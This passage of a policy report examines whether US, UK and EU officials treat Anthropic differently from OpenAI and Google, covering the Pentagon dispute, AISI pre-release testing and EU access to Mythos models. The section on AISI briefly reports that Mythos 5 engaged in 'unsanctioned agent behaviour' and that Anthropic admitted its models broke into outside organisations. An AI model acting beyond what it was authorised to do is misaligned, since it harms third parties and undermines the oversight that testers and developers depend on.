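Anthropic's refusal attracted customers. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, and some people reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT over OpenAI's Pentagon deal. A day at the top of an app chart is weak evidence of lasting trust, however.

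Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Retired military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians also filed in support. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that in October, 17 former national security officials accused the Pentagon of "conclusion first and justification later". The best-known signatories, including Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, had worked for Democratic presidents, but the group had served in administrations of both parties.

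### Officials still wanted Mythos

The government kept pursuing Anthropic's technology throughout the dispute. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let outsiders use Mythos Preview in April. On 17 April Amodei and White House officials discussed working together, in talks the company called "productive and constructive". Lin's order cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying the model. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which had designated Anthropic a security risk weeks earlier.

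The military also used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the contract talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by the partisan site Freedom Bunker in *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This doesn't prove that officials invented the risk, because replacing software takes time and Hegseth had allowed six months for it. Their interest in Mythos, a new Anthropic model, is harder to explain. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch weaknesses in software.

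Michael's distinction makes some sense, since neither of the disputed uses involves patching software. But he had warned in his memo that Anthropic's models might contain hidden "backdoors", and if he believed that, cyber defence was one of the worst places to use them.

In June, officials imposed export controls on Fable 5 but not on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had found the same flaws when Anthropic tested it.

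### Treated like the others

Two later federal actions involved Anthropic alongside other AI developers. On 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against it, Anthropic signed the voluntary White House Accord on the same terms as its main rivals. Trump had said in February that the government would never do business with Anthropic again, so its signing marked at least a partial improvement in relations. The next day, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers.

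The Pentagon has not softened its position. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company's products were "definitely" supply-chain risks. Freedom Bunker also quotes him as complaining that Anthropic forbids the use of its software for "weapons development". But RedState, which is not friendly to the company, reports that Anthropic has allowed that use. Michael may have been thinking of Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms, but he did not accurately describe what it had refused.

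### Why the refusal won both credit and punishment

Anthropic's supporters saw a company that had warned about the abuse of AI and then gave up government business to avoid taking part in it. Anthropic had weakened many of its other commitments once they became hard to keep, but it kept this one despite a direct threat from the president. Its standing with politicians is harder to trace to the dispute with the Pentagon. The National reports that elected officials have seen the company as leaning towards caution since its founding in 2021, long before the dispute.

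Hegseth saw the same refusal as an attempt to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. His objection deserves a serious answer, because nobody elected Amodei, while voters can remove a president and Congress can outlaw mass surveillance. If every supplier imposed its own moral limits, the military's options would depend partly on whose software it had bought.

But a supplier that declines to sell something doesn't stop the government from buying it elsewhere. Hegseth said he had plenty of other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Calling the refusal a "veto" is fair only when there is no substitute. That could happen in the middle of an operation that already relied on Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably insist on settling the terms beforehand. It could have done so by ending the contract, without also trying to cut Anthropic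 off from every military supplier.

In November a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier models when it urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026). Officials may well ask why they should trust a model whose maker says such models could escape human control. Anthropic could answer that this risk is a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons.

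### Signs of standing

Anthropic has a stronger claim to early access than to the other three signs of standing. It was on classified networks by 2024, and it was in talks with the White House within weeks of Trump's order. But its models' abilities explain this at least as well as its reputation does. Michael himself justified the interest in Mythos by citing what the model could do, and other companies now have the access to classified systems that Anthropic has lost.

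The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and took part in testing each new model rather than simply taking the company's word. When Amodei said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, the Pentagon still insisted on terms that would allow that use, overriding Anthropic on safety, where its reputation should have counted most.

Federal officials show little sign of having adopted Anthropic's wording. In his January memo, Hegseth required AI contracts to include the opposite of Anthropic's limits, in a section headed in part "Out with Utopian Idealism". The closest match is the White House Accord's provision for outside evaluators, which came 17 days after Amodei's proposal, but outside auditing is an old idea.

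Anthropic has not received lighter treatment either. The clearest test would be to compare it with a rival that refused the Pentagon the same two uses. No rival has done quite that, but OpenAI may come closest. If OpenAI's "safety layer" contains limits like those Anthropic wanted, the government probably punished Anthropic for objecting in public rather than for the limits themselves. Lin's ruling supports that reading, since she thought officials might well have made a quiet deal with Anthropic after punishing it.

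## Do other regulators treat it differently from its rivals?

Britain and the European Union have mostly treated Anthropic the way they treat OpenAI and Google. Both wanted access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but they also tested OpenAI's most capable models, and there is no sign that either relaxed a rule for Anthropic. The company's influence with officials there seems to come mainly from what its models can do.

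### Britain's agreements with three companies

In the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, dated 13 February 2025, Anthropic and Britain's science and technology department (DSIT) agreed to explore how AI could help people use government services online. They also agreed to continue joint research through the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. The memorandum is not legally binding.

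The institute got its present name at the same time, with "security" replacing "safety", as Meyer (2025) describes in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. Britain was therefore playing down safety just as it signed up the AI company best known for it, and most of the memorandum concerns public services and the economy. This makes it doubtful that ministers chose Anthropic for its caution.

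OpenAI signed its own agreement five months later. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) goes a little further on testing because it includes a possible new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. Google made the most specific promise, offering the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). Anthropic's memorandum has no such clause, although Anthropic was giving the institute access anyway.

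Anthropic did get some work from the relationship. DSIT chose it to help build an assistant for the government website GOV.UK, starting with help for jobseekers. Anthropic describes the project as building on the memorandum. But Google and OpenAI also agreed to explore uses of their models in government, so signing first gave Anthropic a head start at most.

### Tests before release

AISI relies on companies to volunteer their models. Whittaker writes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in October 2025 that they had let AISI and its American counterpart test their safeguards. Google gave AISI access to Gemini 3 before release.

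In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute access equivalent to Google's. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, declined to answer, citing commercial and security sensitivities, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. In March he said the institute had found many weaknesses that developers "such as OpenAI and Anthropic" then dealt with before release (Parallel Parliament reproduces the answer).

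By May the government was telling the House of Commons that the institute had engaged with "all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. "Engaged" could mean months of testing or a few meetings, so Meta and xAI may not have given as much access as the other three.

UK officials took Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview very seriously, but they checked it first. The institute had already tested the model when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* quotes Narayan calling it the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber". It was the first model to complete the institute's cyber range, a simulated network on which models practise attacks. A week after the announcement, ministers warned business leaders about the new threat in the UK government's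 *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), citing the institute's tests as evidence.

Anthropic's good relationship with AISI evidently didn't protect it from criticism. In a report published during the summer, the institute described "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, meaning that the model had done things nobody authorised. Kelly notes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the report came after Anthropic itself admitted that its models had broken into outside organisations.

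### The model Britain didn't get

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a later letter in which the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. Both accounts can be true, since Anthropic could have told the institute that it was excluding foreign organisations without saying why.

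Pressure from Washington is a more likely reason than the institute's criticism of Mythos 5, though the timing looks bad because that criticism had just been published. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Anthropic had special reason to be careful, because three months earlier the US government had forced it to switch off two models.

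But American pressure may not fully explain why Anthropic skipped the British tests. A British spokesperson pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, about a week earlier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Britain therefore briefly had better access to OpenAI's newest model than to Anthropic's. Washington may have treated the two companies differently, its request may have reached OpenAI too late to affect Astra, or Anthropic may have been more cautious than it had to be.

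*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports British fears that Washington would end up reviewing frontier models alone. That hasn't happened so far. On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was again testing the latest models, after the US reversed its policy. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear what Anthropic has since supplied. When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

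### Europe's code and its first questions

European regulators have much stronger legal powers than AISI. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand documents from the developers of the most powerful models, commission independent evaluations and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion, roughly a thousand times the largest fine for a single violation of California's SB 53.

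The Commission also has a voluntary code of practice, which developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic signed it, as did Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI said it would accept only the chapter on safety and security. Signing set Anthropic apart from Meta and partly from xAI, but not from its closest rivals.

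The Commission used Anthropic's signature on the code to put pressure on the company. In April 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier pointed out that companies that follow the code must assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. Anthropic's commitment gave officials a reason to question it about Mythos Preview, even though Europeans couldn't buy the model.

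The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect in August. Later that month, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the Act (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests came after hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They covered safety, security, copyright and transparency, and the Commission hadn't named the recipients, according to the news article *More than 30 AI companies were covered*. Anthropic was probably among them, given how many there were, and nothing suggests that it got easier questions or more time to answer.

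### Which companies do officials trust?

Few officials have spoken publicly about which AI companies they trust. Those who trust Anthropic more than OpenAI have good reason not to say so, because regulators have to appear impartial. Interviews or surveys in which regulators compared the companies would be more useful than ministers' speeches, but there is little public evidence of that kind.

The statements made so far don't favour Anthropic much. British ministers have mostly praised their own institute for getting access to the models. When the European Parliament's internal market committee heard from Anthropic employee Donny Greenberg on 14 July, members pressed him on the security of the company's products and questioned Europe's dependence on American AI (IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*).

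The British government came closer to trusting Anthropic in one clause of the memorandum, where it said it would use the company's Economic Index to understand how AI is spreading through the economy. The index is Anthropic's own data on how people use Claude. Officials can't easily reproduce those figures, so they would have to rely on Anthropic to some extent. But the data concern jobs and productivity, and mistakes in them would matter far less than a mistake about whether a model is dangerous.

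The table compares the companies on the four signs of standing and includes the American evidence. An empty cell means only that there is no clear public evidence.

| Company | Earlier or deeper access | Officials accept its word | Rules use its wording | Lighter treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes: first of the three British memoranda, published by DSIT | Partly: Britain planned to use its economic data, according to DSIT, but tested Mythos Preview, as City AM reports | Partly: the California Legislature's SB 53 shares details with its 2024 letter | No: Harris and Cho report that the Pentagon excluded it |
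| OpenAI | Yes: British memorandum, published by DSIT | No: Britain tested GPT-6 Astra, as The Next Web reports | | Possibly: no export controls on GPT-5.5, which found the same flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests |
| Google | Yes: British memorandum, published by DSIT | No: Britain is testing Gemini 4 Argon, as The Indian Express reports | | |
| Meta | | | | |
| xAI | Yes: the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Harris and Cho | | | |

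Only Anthropic has an entry under wording, and it comes from a state legislature. Anthropic's access in Britain is much like OpenAI's and Google's. In the clearest case of governments treating the companies with different severity, they treated Anthropic more harshly.

### Why governments wanted Mythos Preview

Anthropic could owe its access to officials to its reputation for safety, to a model that governments need, or to lobbying. The struggle over Mythos Preview helps to separate these explanations because they predict different behaviour:

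- If reputation mattered most, officials should have preferred Anthropic to OpenAI even when OpenAI offered a comparable model.
- If they needed the model, they should have pursued any company that had one, however they felt about it.
- If lobbying mattered most, Anthropic's access should have improved after it spent money or hired well-connected people.

Britain had access to Mythos Preview before the announcement. In June it was still the only government outside the US known to have had access, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. The European Commission spent weeks asking for the model without success. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that OpenAI was meanwhile sharing its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the AI Office and with European governments and businesses.

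Shortly before OpenAI offered its model, Anthropic had turned down a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier put more pressure on the company by saying that once the AI Office's new powers took effect, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", as quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

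Part of the delay came from Washington. According to Quartz (2026), the US government had blocked at least some of Anthropic's attempts to let more organisations use the model, and Anthropic insisted on American clearance before giving it to foreign governments. In late May, after Commission officials flew to San Francisco, Anthropic offered access to ENISA. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that the agency would join Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defending software. They still had to agree on terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while the agency used the model.

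When the US cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, the Commission replied that such measures must not discriminate against partners, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. On 1 July it confirmed that the offer to ENISA had still not led to access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

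ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, months after its release, but didn't get Mythos 5.1 (Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*, 2026). It was also testing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only that month (BDM, *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

The Commission still wanted Mythos after Anthropic had turned down a meeting, even though OpenAI had been quicker to help. This is the best evidence that need mattered more than trust. Officials wanted OpenAI's models as well. If they had mainly wanted to deal with a careful or cooperative company, they could have concentrated on whichever one impressed them more. Britain likewise tested models from several developers.

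Britain has no major AI developer of its own, which makes the need more pressing. In UK Sovereign AI's *24 months*, Liz Kendall, who was technology secretary when Britain signed with Google, compares access to advanced AI with access to energy or ammunition. In a University of Surrey white paper, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski reach a similar conclusion about the country's dependence on foreign models, arguing that competing directly with the US and China is nearly impossible.

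Reputation may still have helped earlier on. Britain signed its memorandum with Anthropic 14 months before Mythos Preview, when the company's best models were slightly behind OpenAI's. The Australian Government (2026) published a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April, six days before the company announced Mythos Preview. Officials might also have paid less attention to a warning about dangerous hacking abilities from a company that often exaggerated. But Britain soon made similar agreements with OpenAI and Google, so a reputation for safety wasn't necessary. It also didn't get Brussels access to the model any sooner, though Anthropic had much the same reputation there as in London.

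Lobbying by Anthropic explains the Mythos episode least well, because governments were lobbying the company. But Anthropic also lobbies governments, and it has hired people who know the British government well. Rishi Sunak, who launched AISI as prime minister, became a senior adviser to the company after leaving office. The committee that vets such appointments found no suggestion that he had made decisions in expectation of the job, according to the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. The letter cites Anthropic's existing memorandum with Britain, so the appointment can't have led to it.

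Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026. He planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on research, much of it related to AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford then resigned from the agency, according to a letter from Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee.

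Clifford's appointment came too late to explain why Britain tested Mythos Preview in April, and it didn't secure Mythos 5.1 for AISI. It could matter more when ministers decide whether testing should remain voluntary, because he knows the officials who will advise them. Byrne has asked the government whether it will review its rules on moves between senior public roles and large technology companies.
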